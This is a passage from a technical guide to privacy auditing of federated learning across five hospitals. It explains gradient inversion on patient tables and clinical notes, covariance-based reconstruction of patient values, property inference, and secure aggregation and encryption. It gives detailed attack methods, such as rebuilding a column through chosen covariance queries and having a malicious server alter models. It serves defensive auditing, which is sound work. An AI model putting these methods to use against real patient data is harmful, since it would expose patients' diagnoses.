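E should then split its patients at random, train on one half and use the other half as non-members, so that both groups come from the same scanner. All of a patient's images must stay in the same half. With about 100 non-members, a single false positive already reaches a 1% limit on the false-positive rate, so E should repeat the split and the training many times. The repeated runs also provide the shadow models for LiRA and show which patients the attack repeatedly identifies. An agent can now do much of the work of writing the code and supervising the runs, which would once have taken a specialist weeks.

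The agent can leak patient data. In Eniolade's set-up, the agent's programs ran in a container without internet access, but the AI models ran on their providers' computers and received whatever the programs printed. If a program prints a patient's record, the record leaves the hospital. E should have the agent develop the attack on public X-rays, then disconnect the agent before running the finished code on its own patients' data.

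## Testing tables, clinical text and shared statistics

Much of a hospital's data is tables of diagnoses and laboratory values, or free text such as discharge summaries. A blood group or a word in a note comes from a limited list of possibilities, so an attacker can sometimes check each one instead of searching through continuous values, as with image pixels. In some health federations, hospitals share statistics such as averages and regression coefficients instead of training neural networks. These statistics can also reveal individual patients' values.

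### Reconstructing rows of a patient table

Suppose the five hospitals train a network to predict readmission from each patient's age, kidney function, sex and blood group. Age and kidney function are continuous, so gradient matching can adjust them in small steps, as it does with pixels. Blood group is categorical, so the network receives it as four numbers, one each for A, B, AB and O, with a 1 for the patient's group and 0 for the rest. If the search adjusts these numbers in small steps too, it may settle on a mixture such as 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, which doesn't correspond to any blood group. A different starting point may lead to a different mixture.

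Failed reconstructions are also harder to notice in tables than in images. A failed image reconstruction is often visibly noisy, but a failed table reconstruction gives something like "female, 54, blood group A", which looks as believable as the true record.

*TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) tackled both problems. Its attack passes each categorical field through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1, and, at the end of the search, picks the category with the largest share. It runs the search many times from different starting points. Because each run may return the patients in a different order, the attack matches up the rows before taking the median of each field.

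The attacker can also compare the repeated runs to judge which fields to trust. If nearly all of them return blood group A for a patient, that value is probably right, but if they split evenly between A and O, either value is little better than a guess. Vero and colleagues measure this disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the runs agree.

The test of the attack used census records, an untrained network with two hidden layers, and one training step. The attacker knew the labels. A continuous value counted as correct if it fell within a set distance of the true one.

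| Records in the batch | Fields correct, TabLeak | Fields correct, cosine matching | Fields correct, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2% | 91.1% | 53.9% |
| 32 | 79.3% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| 128 | 71.4% | 59.5% | 61.2% |

At 128 records, TabLeak beat guessing by only ten percentage points. However, the quarter of fields with the lowest entropy were about 94% correct, so an attacker could keep those and discard the rest. Some of that accuracy may come from fields in which almost everyone has the same value. If 98% of a hospital's patients are HIV-negative, an attack that always predicts "negative" is 98% accurate and reveals nothing. An auditor should therefore compare the attack's accuracy on each field with that of always guessing the most common value, and check separately how often the attack finds rare values.

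Categorical fields leaked more than continuous ones, which were recovered with up to 30 points lower accuracy. This is a problem for hospitals because many of the most sensitive fields, such as a test result or a psychiatric diagnosis, are categorical.

Multiple local steps also protected tables less than they protected X-rays. When a client trained on 32 records for ten epochs of four batches each, or 40 steps, TabLeak still recovered 73.7% of the fields, compared with 57.7% for guessing. Hospital E takes slightly fewer steps but has 200 records. The attack's accuracy fell as the network learned, from 79.1% in the first epoch to 64.5% in the fifteenth, but a server that keeps every update can attack the early ones.

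Leakage also depends on the model. With batches of 32, the attack recovered 89.6% of the fields from a larger network but did worse than guessing on a logistic regression. A logistic regression is still exposed when the batch is a single record. It is a single neuron, so dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient returns the patient's whole record. Vero and colleagues' description of linear models as "seemingly unbreakable under realistic assumptions" therefore can't hold for a batch of one. Neural networks for tables usually begin with a fully connected layer that receives the record directly, so they are vulnerable to the same division and its extensions to larger batches. A server could therefore recover more than TabLeak's scores suggest.

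*BCFL-DAI-PUB*, a later study of credit records, shows that training with a batch size of one can leak a lot of information even after 50 rounds. In its baseline system, an attacker inferred gender with 93% accuracy. A model trained only on the reconstructed records could predict who would default with an AUC of 0.823.

### How a language model's update reveals words

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. *AEGIS* (2026) explains that if a hospital trains the table of embeddings, the gradient has non-zero rows only for tokens that were in the text. A non-zero row for "methadone" would reveal to the server that some patient's note mentions it.

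Hospitals can freeze this table, but the attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another, also leak. Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, use the gradient of the weights W in the first such layer:

∂ℓ/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂ℓ/∂Q

Z holds the embeddings of all the tokens in the batch, and Q is the layer's output for them. Under the formula, every column of the gradient is a linear combination of those embeddings.

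Suppose embeddings have only three numbers, and a note contains two tokens, "fever" (1, 0, 1) and "cough" (0, 1, 1). One gradient column might be 0.3 × fever − 0.2 × cough, or (0.3, −0.2, 0.1). In any mixture of these two embeddings, the third number equals the sum of the first two. The server can find this rule from the gradient and then test every token in the vocabulary against it. "Fever" passes because 1 + 0 = 1, while "fracture" (1, 1, 0) fails because 1 + 1 is not 0.

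The test stops working if the note contains a third token whose embedding breaks the rule. Mixtures of the three embeddings can then produce any three numbers, so every token in the vocabulary passes. In general, the test works only if the batch contains fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers. An embedding has 768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa-2.

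DAGER orders the tokens by applying the same test to the second attention layer. In left-to-right models, that layer's input at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can build a sentence one token at a time and keep only the partial sentences that pass the test.

Petrov and colleagues recovered batches of 128 short sentences from LLaMa-2 almost perfectly, with ROUGE-1 scores between 98.2 and 99.7. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words on a scale of 0 to 100. With GPT-2, the score on film reviews was 98.0 for a batch of 32 but only 2.8 for a batch of 64, which had too many tokens. A bigger model can therefore leak more text. The attack was less successful on BERT, scoring between 37 and 74 for batches of eight. BERT reads in both directions, so the attacker has to test whole sentences at once.

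Federated averaging gave little protection against DAGER, which still scored 95.4 when a client trained on 16 film reviews for 40 local steps. The client's weight change adds up 40 gradients. Each gradient mixes embeddings from the same reviews, so the sum does too.

Hospital notes are much longer than film reviews. Eight discharge summaries of 500 tokens each would nearly reach LLaMa-2's limit. If hospital E trained on 200 of them between updates, the 100,000 tokens would probably exceed the limit, even allowing for repeated words. But DAGER could recover text from a hospital that sends an update after each small batch.

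### Smaller updates from fine-tuning

Most hospitals would adapt an existing language model with a method such as LoRA. The rank of LoRA's small added matrices limits how many independent mixtures the server sees. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) point out in *MineGrad* that DAGER then works only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank, which is typically between 1 and 64. At rank 16, many single sentences would be too long. Petrov and colleagues obtained scores of 94 to 95 with LoRA, but they used a rank of 256.

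Other attacks get past this limit. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) searches for embeddings that fit the gradient and penalises changes in directions the gradient gives no information about. For batches of four short sentences on BERT, it scored 91.6 on full updates, 72.5 on updates from a form of LoRA, and 49.6 on updates from adapters, which are small extra layers inserted into the model.

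*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports much more success against adapters. The attack divides weight gradients by bias gradients to find which tokens were present, then assembles sentences and checks each against the gradient of a later adapter. On Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered batches of 128 sentences perfectly, using adapters half as wide as the model's hidden layers. Adapter width caps the number of tokens the attack can recover, so narrower adapters leak less. The attack does not apply directly to LoRA.

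Chen and colleagues also report that DAGER recovered nothing from Qwen. This is weak evidence that DAGER fails on adapters, because they tested their own version of it. They believed DAGER's code was not public, although Petrov and colleagues link to it.

A malicious server can get around the rank limit by altering the model before the hospitals download it. Sami and colleagues change the LoRA matrices and the numbers that mark each token's position, so that each column of one matrix mostly reveals the token at one chosen position. Different layers reveal different positions. With rank 16 and 11 usable layers, the server could target up to 176 positions. They argue that participants often download pretrained models without verifying them. Hospitals that compare the model's hash with that of the public original would detect the altered position numbers.

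### Tests on clinical notes

Meerza and colleagues also attacked full updates from models trained on MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. The server was honest-but-curious. These are their results for GPT-2, where ROUGE-2 measures the overlap in pairs of consecutive words:

| Notes in the batch | ROUGE-1, DAGER | ROUGE-1, FedSpy-LLM | ROUGE-2, FedSpy-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
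| 16 | 71.2 | 77.0 | 70.4 |
| 32 | 41.2 | 53.6 | 39.4 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 7.6 |

Both attacks did worse on clinical notes than on short sentences. The score of 20.2 may also partly reflect words that appear in almost any note, so an audit should compare it with the score of a typical note from another hospital. The leak is clear at smaller batch sizes. From a batch of four on BERT, Meerza and colleagues recovered most of a note about a newborn admitted to intensive care for suspected sepsis. Only the word "sepsis" was badly garbled, and the recovered text included all but the last letter of the baby's surname as it appears in the de-identified record.

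In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious server, as MedLeak did with medical abstracts. Their server added a sorting layer directly after the embeddings of a small language model. They split discharge summaries and radiology reports into sequences of 32 tokens and recovered 27–75% of the sequences exactly. For discharge summaries, the rate fell from 65–70% with batches of 64 sequences to about 28% with batches of 256. One report supplies 5 to 40 sequences, so a batch of 64 corresponds to only about 2 to 13 whole reports. Switching to a radiology tokenizer, which divides medical terms differently, made no significant difference.

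Parampottupadam and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound, because the hospitals had no defences. The added layer increased the model's size by about 1.4%, so a check of the architecture would catch it.

Failed attacks on text are weak evidence of safety. *TIGER* (2026) notes that attacks that filter tokens one by one are sensitive to small numerical disturbances, so their failure may understate the risk. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) likewise argues that researchers have underestimated the threat in practical training. Hospital E should therefore try both a filtering attack and a search-based one on its own notes. It should also count recovered names, dates and rare diagnoses separately, since an attack with a low ROUGE score can still identify a patient.

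### Rebuilding a column from covariances

In some federations, an analyst sends commands to each hospital and receives only summary statistics. DataSHIELD, an open-source system used in biomedical research, works this way and restricts analysts to approved functions. *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* (Huth, Arruda and colleagues, 2023) showed that two of these functions, the mean and the covariance, are enough to rebuild patients' values if the analyst can also send a list of numbers to the hospital. The attacker could be the analyst or whoever controls the central hub.

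The covariance of two columns measures how far they rise and fall together. For a column x with n patients and a list y chosen by the analyst,

Cov(x, y) = (Σ xᵢyᵢ − n · mean(x) · mean(y)) / (n − 1)

The analyst knows everything here except the individual values xᵢ. Suppose a hospital has eight patients with body mass indexes of 22, 31, 27, 24, 38, 26, 29 and 27. The analyst wants the fifth value and asks three questions:

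1. What is the mean? The hospital answers 28.
2. What is the covariance with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8? The answer is 18/7, or about 2.571.
3. What is the covariance with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, **6**, 6, 7, 8? The answer is 28/7, or 4.

The two lists differ only at the fifth patient, so the difference between the answers depends only on that patient's value and the mean:

x₅ = (n − 1) × (4 − 18/7) + mean = 7 × 10/7 + 28 = 38

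Every answer is a summary of all eight patients, yet together they reveal one patient's exact value.

Huth and colleagues rebuilt a whole column by sending as many independent lists as there were patients and solving the resulting equations. In DataSHIELD 6.2.0, they recovered 250 synthetic body mass index values with a largest error of 2 × 10⁻¹². An analyst can repeat this for age, sex and diagnosis, then combine the columns into complete patient records because the rows stay in the same order.

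### Minimum counts and query limits

A minimum cell count prevents a system from answering queries about very small groups. DataSHIELD required more than six patients for a covariance and at least three occurrences of each value in a two-valued column. The second rule blocks the most obvious query, a list with a 1 for the target patient and 0 for everyone else, but not the lists above, which contain many different values.

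Simple counts have the same weakness. Suppose an analyst knows that exactly one of E's patients was born on 3 May 1961. The analyst asks how many of E's patients have HIV, then how many of those were born on any other date. If the answers are 12 and 11, the patient born on 3 May has HIV. A rule that blocks counts below five would allow both answers, because it checks each one separately.

Limiting the number of queries makes it harder to rebuild a large column. At hospital E, the full attack needs 200 covariances and one mean. But a limit of 50 covariances would still expose 49 patients, because the analyst can use one list as a baseline and change a different patient's entry in it for each remaining query. Two analysts who pool their answers could expose more. The limit would also obstruct honest research, since a study of 20 variables has 190 pairwise covariances.

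Adding random noise to each answer doesn't solve the problem if the analyst can repeat the attack, because errors that average zero cancel out. Averaging 100 repetitions reduces the typical error to about a tenth. A system could return the same noisy answer whenever someone repeats a query, but the analyst could send new lists instead. Huth and colleagues found that a formal privacy budget, which counts the information released by every answer, stopped the attack, but at the strict settings they tested, a single covariance used up the whole budget.

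The researchers recommend preventing analysts from creating columns whose values they already know. They worked with DataSHIELD's developers to identify the risky functions, which the developers planned to block by default in version 6.4. A hospital should check which version it runs and whether anyone has re-enabled those functions.

On platforms that accept an analyst's own code, a code reviewer should also reject any regression in which the analyst supplies a variable patient by patient. A regression of body mass index (x) on the list y has the slope Cov(x, y) / Var(y), so an analyst who knows y can multiply the slope by Var(y) to recover the covariance. Huth and colleagues showed with a proof of concept that this could work on platforms such as NVIDIA FLARE.

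### Inferring a hospital's patient mix

A server may also learn about a hospital's patients as a group, most simply the share with each diagnosis. *FRIDA* (2024) describes attacks that estimate this share from the last layer's gradients, the previous model and the number of records, all of which a server in plain federated averaging has or can approximate. For a single training step, the last layer's bias gradient for a diagnosis is the average predicted probability minus the share of the batch with that diagnosis. If the gradient for pneumonia is −0.15 and the server estimates from public X-rays that the model predicts an average probability of 0.20, about 35% of the batch had pneumonia. The estimate is rougher after many local steps.

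Other properties, such as the share of patients from an ethnic minority, may be unrelated to the model's task. *Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning* (2022) explains how the server can detect one. The server uses outside data to produce updates with and without the property, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and applies the classifier to the hospital's update. A colluding hospital can make this easier. According to *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a participant can train its own copy of the model to recognise the property as well as perform the agreed task, which pushes the shared model to separate data with the property from data without it.

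Secure aggregation hides individual updates but does not always prevent property inference. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) showed that a passive server could often still attribute a property to a particular client. Records of which clients joined each round could help. If signs of a property appear only in rounds that one client joined, that client is the likely source.

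Many of the properties a server can infer about a hospital's data are harmless or already public, such as a rise in pneumonia cases in winter. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) is therefore too general in calling property inference a greater threat than membership inference.

As with membership inference, the risk to patients is greatest when nearly everyone in the data has the same sensitive property. Timing can also expose an individual. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* describes attacks that infer when a sensitive property first appears. If E adds one patient between two rounds and signs of a rare infection then appear, the server's operator can guess who has it. For the hospital, the main danger is an operator with a competing interest, such as an insurer that could use evidence of an expensive patient mix in price negotiations.

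E can test for this by drawing training sets from its own records and varying the share of records that have a sensitive property, for example 10% in one set and 30% in another. If a classifier can tell the resulting updates apart, the server may be able to as well. E should choose the properties with clinicians and patient representatives, who are more likely than engineers to know which ones would cause harm if revealed.

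## Hiding each hospital's update from the server

Most of the attacks described so far work better when the server can read each hospital's update separately. But federated averaging needs only the weighted sum of the updates, and hospitals can use cryptography to give the server that sum and nothing else. In secure aggregation, each hospital adds random numbers, called masks, to its update, and the masks cancel out in the sum. In homomorphic encryption, the server adds up encrypted updates that it can't read.

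### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known protocol, which was designed at Google for mobile phones. Suppose only hospitals A, B and C take part in a round, and their updates for one of the network's parameters are 4, 7 and −2, already multiplied by each hospital's weight in the average. Before sending anything, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random mask: 10 for A and B, −3 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. One hospital in each pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

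| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 10 − 3 | 11 |
| B | 7 | − 10 + 5 | 2 |
| C | −2 | + 3 − 5 | −4 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The server sees 11, 2 and −4, which add up to 9, the same as the original updates.

With masks this small, the server could still roughly estimate each update. The real protocol turns updates into whole numbers and wraps them around at a large limit, as a clock wraps around at 12. A mask is equally likely to be any number below the limit, so a masked value is consistent with every possible update.

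An X-ray classifier such as a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so each pair of hospitals needs 11 million masks. The pair generates them from one short secret, which it creates using Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Each hospital publishes a public key and keeps a private one. Hospital A combines its private key with B's public key, and B does the reverse. Both get the same secret, which nobody else should be able to work out from the public keys alone. A pseudorandom generator then expands the secret into the full list of masks.

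The public keys travel through the server, so a malicious server could send hospital E four keys of its own in place of the other hospitals' keys. It would then know every mask E uses. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore assume that participants have registered identities and sign their keys. The five hospitals can check each other's signatures through the same independent channel they use to compare model hashes.

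### When a hospital drops out

If C's connection fails before it sends its −4, the server's total is 11 + 2 = 13, but A's and B's updates add up to 11. The extra 2 comes from the masks A and B agreed with C, −3 and 5, which no longer cancel.

To prepare for this, each hospital splits its private key into shares at the start and gives one to every participant. Any t shares can rebuild the key, but fewer than t reveal nothing about it. When C drops out, the others send the server their shares of C's key. The server rebuilds the key, computes the two leftover masks and subtracts them.

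This recovery could expose C's update if C's connection was only slow. When the −4 arrives, the server already has C's masks and can work out that the update was −2. A malicious server could do the same by falsely reporting that C had dropped out. Each hospital therefore adds a second mask that it shares with no partner. If C's second mask is 6, C sends 2 instead of −4. A server that removes the masks C agreed with A and B then gets 4, which doesn't reveal the −2.

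Each hospital also splits its second mask into shares. The others release their shares of a hospital's private key if it dropped out, or their shares of its second mask if it stayed. An honest hospital never releases both kinds of share for the same participant.

A malicious server could try to collect both kinds by telling some hospitals that C had dropped out and others that it hadn't. To succeed, it needs t shares of each kind, or 2t in total. With n hospitals, of which c collude with the server, the honest ones supply one share each and the colluding ones two, which makes n + c. The protocol is therefore secure against this attack if

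2t > n + c

With five hospitals and one colluder, t must be at least 4, so the federation can lose one hospital in a round and still obtain a sum. In the version of the protocol that protects against malicious servers, hospitals also sign the list of participants who stayed, which exposes contradictory reports.

Hospitals drop out less often than phones. *FederBoost* (2020) assumes its participants are large organisations that stay until the end, so it uses a simpler protocol. If a site fails under this protocol, the federation has to repeat the round with new masks.

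### What masking costs

For a small federation, masking adds very little data traffic. Under Bonawitz and colleagues' formula, the keys and shares for five participants take up about one kilobyte per hospital. Each masked weight needs enough bits to hold the sum across hospitals. If hospitals round each weight change to 16 bits and multiply it by their number of images, the sum over 32,000 images fits in 31 bits. An ordinary update usually takes 32 bits per weight, so the masked update is no larger. For a model with 11 million weights, either one is about 44 megabytes.

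The computing time is also short. In Bonawitz and colleagues' test with 500 clients and 100,000 weights, each client generated about 50 million random numbers, and the masking step took 0.7 seconds on one processor core. A hospital in the five-hospital federation would generate about 55 million. Dropouts add a lot of computing time only in large federations. With 1,000 clients, the server's computing time rose from 5 seconds to nearly 7 minutes when 30% of them dropped out. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding masks after dropouts as the main obstacle to serving many users.

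*Secure federated learning for Alzheimer's disease detection* (Mitrovska, Safari and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on accuracy. The researchers trained a network on brain MRI scans from 618 people, 166 of whom had Alzheimer's disease, and divided the data among simulated hospitals. Their version of secure aggregation uses random pieces instead of masks. Each hospital splits its update into pieces that add up to the original and sends one to each of the other hospitals. Each hospital then adds up the pieces it holds and sends the server only the total.

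| Division of the data | Pooled training | Federated averaging | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal hospitals | 83.3% | 82.9% | 82.1% |
| Four equal hospitals | 83.3% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Three unequal hospitals | 82.6% | 81.6% | 81.6% |

Secure aggregation lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points across all six scenarios tested, well within the variation between repeated runs. The researchers attribute the small differences to rounding. Splitting uses more bandwidth than masking because every piece is as long as the whole update, so a hospital in a federation of five would send about five times as much data.

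### Adding up encrypted updates

With homomorphic encryption, the server combines the hospitals' encrypted updates, and decrypting the result gives the sum of the original updates. The hospitals can split the decryption key so that none of them can decrypt anything alone.

In a toy version, hospitals A, B and C choose the secret shares 3, 5 and 4, which add up to a private key of 12 that no hospital knows. Each hospital multiplies a public number, 5, by its share and publishes the result. The results are 15, 25 and 20, which add up to 60, so the public key is the pair 5 and 60. To encrypt an update, a hospital multiplies both numbers in the pair by a random number of its own, then adds the update to the second result.

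| Hospital | Update | Random number | Encrypted update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 10, 124 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 15, 187 |
| C | −2 | 1 | 5, 58 |
| Sum | 9 | | 30, 369 |

The server adds up the encrypted updates and sends the 30 to the hospitals. Each hospital multiplies 30 by its share, and they return 90, 150 and 120, which add up to 360. Subtracting 360 from 369 gives 9.

Anyone could break this toy scheme by dividing 60 by 5 to get the private key. Modern schemes prevent this by replacing each number with a polynomial that has thousands of coefficients and adding small random errors, which rounding removes at the end. Finding the key despite the errors is a lattice problem called Ring-LWE, where LWE stands for "learning with errors". A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

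Unlike masking, homomorphic encryption can hide even the sum from the server if the hospitals send their partial results to each other instead of to the server. The server then can't study the shared model, unless it also has to evaluate the model or distribute it unencrypted.

Before the hospitals help to decrypt a value, they should check that it is the sum of all the encrypted updates. Otherwise, a malicious server could send them C's encrypted 5 instead of the encrypted total of 30, and their answers would reveal C's update. Some simpler systems give every hospital the same complete private key, so a single colluding hospital can decrypt everyone's updates for the server.

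Mitrovska and colleagues note that an earlier Alzheimer's study by Stripelis and colleagues used homomorphic encryption, but they object that such methods usually need a lot of computation to train and run neural networks. This objection is strongest when the network itself runs on encrypted data. It applies less to federated averaging, where the hospitals train on unencrypted records and the server only has to add their encrypted updates.

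Traffic is a bigger problem. Suppose each polynomial has 8,192 coefficients of 200 bits each, and one encrypted block holds 4,096 weights. A block consists of two polynomials, so it takes up about 410 kilobytes, or 100 bytes per weight instead of four. Each hospital's upload for the X-ray classifier would grow from 44 megabytes to about 1.1 gigabytes per round, not counting any traffic for decryption. At 100 megabits per second, the upload would take about 88 seconds instead of 3.5.

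If the hospitals train only the last layer, as in FLIP's British–Thai run, encryption adds almost no overhead. The last layer of a ResNet-18 with five findings has 2,565 weights and biases, which fit in one block. These figures depend on the encryption settings, so a federation should time a full round with its own model before choosing between encryption and masks.

### What the sum reveals about five unequal hospitals

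A sum of five updates hides large hospitals less well than small ones. In the first round of the five-hospital example, one model parameter changed by +0.020 at A and +0.200 at E, and the weighted sum of all five changes was 0.0154. The server can estimate A's change by dividing this sum by A's weight in it, 0.625. The result is 0.0246, only 23% too high. The same method gives 2.46 for E, about twelve times the true value, because E's weight is only 0.00625.

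Secure aggregation therefore gives the most protection to hospital E, whose patients are also the most exposed. It hides hospital A's update poorly, but A's patients are less exposed because the update combines 20,000 images and 3,125 local steps.

Collusion changes this, because the server can subtract each colluding hospital's update from the sum.

| Hospitals helping the server | Hospitals left in the sum | Largest share of the remaining images |
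|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D, E | A, 62.5% |
| A | B, C, D, E | B, 66.7% |
| B | A, C, D, E | A, 83.3% |
| B and C | A, D, E | A, 95.2% |
| B, C and D | A, E | A, 99.0% |
| A, B, C and D | E | E, 100% |

In the last row, the server subtracts the four known contributions from 0.015375 and divides the remaining 0.00125 by E's weight to get exactly 0.200. No aggregation protocol can prevent this subtraction, so Mitrovska and colleagues did not test secure aggregation in their two-hospital scenarios.

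The protection can be weaker than the number of hospitals in a contract suggests. If A and B belong to one hospital group whose IT department also runs the server, the sum hides only C's, D's and E's updates from that department, and C supplies three quarters of those three hospitals' images.

The hospitals must also mask everything they send. If they send batch normalization statistics separately without masking them, the server can still read each hospital's values. The hospitals can mask their record counts too. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the sum of the counts, so each hospital's patient count stays hidden. The hospitals should agree on how to compute the weights, because a server that controlled them could set all but one to zero and read that hospital's update.

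The sum of the hospitals' updates can reveal sensitive facts even when secure aggregation hides each update. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a language model, where the server may learn that someone in the group used a word but not who. Similarly, if the summed gradient shows that some hospital's notes mention a rare disease, secure aggregation hides only which hospital it was. A malicious server can remove even this protection by sending different models to different hospitals, as MedLeak does. Pasquini and colleagues stress that this works against any secure aggregation protocol, however good its cryptography.

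### Comparing rounds with and without a hospital

If hospital E misses a round, the server can compare that round's sum with one that includes E. If the other hospitals' updates were the same in both rounds, the difference would equal E's contribution.

In ordinary training, the hospitals' updates differ between rounds because each round starts from new weights. This protects E well against a single comparison. A contributed 0.0125 to the example weight, so a change of one tenth in A's contribution between rounds would be as large as E's entire contribution of 0.00125. A is much easier to isolate, since its absence removes most of the sum.

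Each round gives the server another equation, consisting of the sum of the updates and the attendance record of which hospitals contributed to it. If attendance varies enough, the server can solve for the hospitals' typical updates, and errors from round to round partly average out. The attack in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* makes this easier by separating only a few useful features of the updates, which gave more accurate membership inference than trying to separate the complete updates. The attack also trains a new inference model for each round and combines the results.

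A malicious server can make the comparison exact by sending out the same weights twice, first to all five hospitals and then to all except E. If the training software shuffles the images with a fixed random seed, A, B, C and D each return the same update both times, and the server can find E's update by subtraction. The hospitals' software should keep hashes of previous models and refuse to train the same model twice.

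The simplest defence is to require all five hospitals in every round. If attendance never varies, every equation has the same five unknowns and the server can't separate them this way. In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, this means setting t to 5, so a round with a missing hospital produces no sum. One hospital's maintenance work would then stop training for everyone, but five hospitals can plan for this more easily than thousands of phone users.

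### Membership inference from a sum

Many papers have assumed that secure aggregation gives strong privacy within a single round. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tests this assumption with an attack in which the server knows two updates that a client might have sent and uses the sum of all clients' updates to decide which one it was. The server treats the other clients' updates as noise and estimates their mean and variation by simulating the training on similar data.

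In the simulated federations, 60 to 90 clients took part in a round. One model, trained on census records, had 210 weights, and the other, trained on handwritten digits, had 7,850. For the census model, the server could keep both its false-positive and false-negative rates to about 0.5%. It did even better on the larger model, and adding more clients helped only slightly.

Their explanation is that every weight provides a small clue. With d weights and n other clients, they show that the most distinguishable pair of updates is separated by at least

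Δ ≥ 2√(d / n)

where Δ is the distance between the two updates, measured in standard deviations of the noise. For a single weight and 89 other clients, the bound is about 0.2, so the two updates would be hard to tell apart. For 210 weights it is 3.1, which would allow the server to keep both error rates at about 6%. For 11 million weights and four other hospitals, it is over 3,000. The derivation assumes many clients, so this last figure is not a reliable estimate, but a large network with five participants is clearly at the unfavourable end.

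The attack identifies an update and not a patient, so the paper's title is broader than its experiment. Ngo and colleagues searched thousands of simulated updates for the pair easiest to tell apart. To test for one patient at hospital E, the server would need E's update with and without that patient, so it would have to know the other 199 patients' images. Those two updates would also be much more alike than the pair in the experiment. The result shows secure aggregation provides no general guarantee, but it doesn't measure how often a server could identify a real patient.

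Mitrovska and colleagues tested membership inference on individual brain scans. Their attacker had the parameters available to the server and trained a shadow model on separate data. The attack identified a chosen hospital's training scans under plain federated averaging but failed under secure aggregation. Raggio and colleagues found a similar drop in attack success in their brain-scan federation.

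In these tests, the attacker tried to tell whether a scan came from one particular hospital. Mitrovska and colleagues acknowledge that, with or without secure aggregation, the attack should in theory work as well as it does on a model trained on pooled data if the attacker only wants to know whether the scan was somewhere in the federation's data. Their attack on the pooled model succeeded.

How much secure aggregation helps a patient therefore depends on which fact is sensitive. If E is a tuberculosis clinic and the other four are general hospitals, hiding which hospital treated the patient also hides the diagnosis. But if all five hospitals contribute only tuberculosis patients, knowing that the patient is in the federation's data is enough to reveal the diagnosis.

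*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a federation of pharmaceutical companies in which a participant could learn that some company had trained on a certain sample, but not which one, as long as all the companies joined every round. With legal controls also in place, the project considered the remaining risk acceptable. That reasoning fits trade secrets better than diagnoses, because a company mainly wants to hide its own interest in a compound.

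The combined result can also leak information when the model is not a neural network. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a federation that finds common patterns in donors' immune cells. Donors whose data helped to define the patterns tend to fit them more closely than other people do, so an attacker can test for membership by measuring how closely a person fits. The study notes that secure aggregation hides the intermediate messages but does not limit what the published patterns reveal about a donor. Adding noise to the sum can set such a limit.

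### Corrupted updates become harder to find

A server that can read individual updates can check them for errors and sabotage. It might notice that one hospital's update is ten times as large as the rest, or remove each update in turn to see which one damages the model. Secure aggregation prevents both checks. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that secure aggregation lets an attacker submit any erroneous parameters, and that testing the combined model may not expose them, partly because the server may have no suitable test data.

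Masking also removes the limit on a small hospital's influence. E is supposed to multiply its update by 0.00625 before masking it. If a faulty or malicious program at E skips this step, E's change of +0.200 enters the sum at full size, 160 times too large, and the shared weight moves by about 0.21 instead of 0.015.

Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol does not check the values that participants submit. They suggest that participants could prove cryptographically that their values are within the allowed range, but found that with the techniques available in 2017, even one such proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol. When a result is obviously wrong, they propose repeating the round with a different set of participants. This is risky with five hospitals, because leaving out one at a time to find the source of the error lets the server compare the results and uncover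 individual updates.

Revealing sums for smaller groups has a similar drawback. If the server sees one sum for A and B and another for C, D and E, it can tell which group caused a problem, but A supplies 71% of the images in the first group and C supplies 75% in the second.

Hospitals can do most of the checking themselves. Each hospital's software can limit the size of its update before masking, and each hospital can test the new shared model on data from patients it kept out of training. If several hospitals see a sudden drop in accuracy, they return to the previous model and inspect their own data and logs. These measures suit hospitals that are more likely to make mistakes, such as mislabelling images, than to attack each other. They would not stop a hospital that deliberately altered its software.

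Hiding individual updates also makes it harder to measure how much each participant contributes, a problem the drug-discovery project encountered. A federation that pays hospitals according to the value of their data would have to use another measure, such as the number of records.

### The lattice results of November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, including a quantum algorithm that attacks some versions of Ring-LWE. Many homomorphic encryption schemes rely on Ring-LWE, so a federation that uses such a scheme needs to know whether its updates are still safe.

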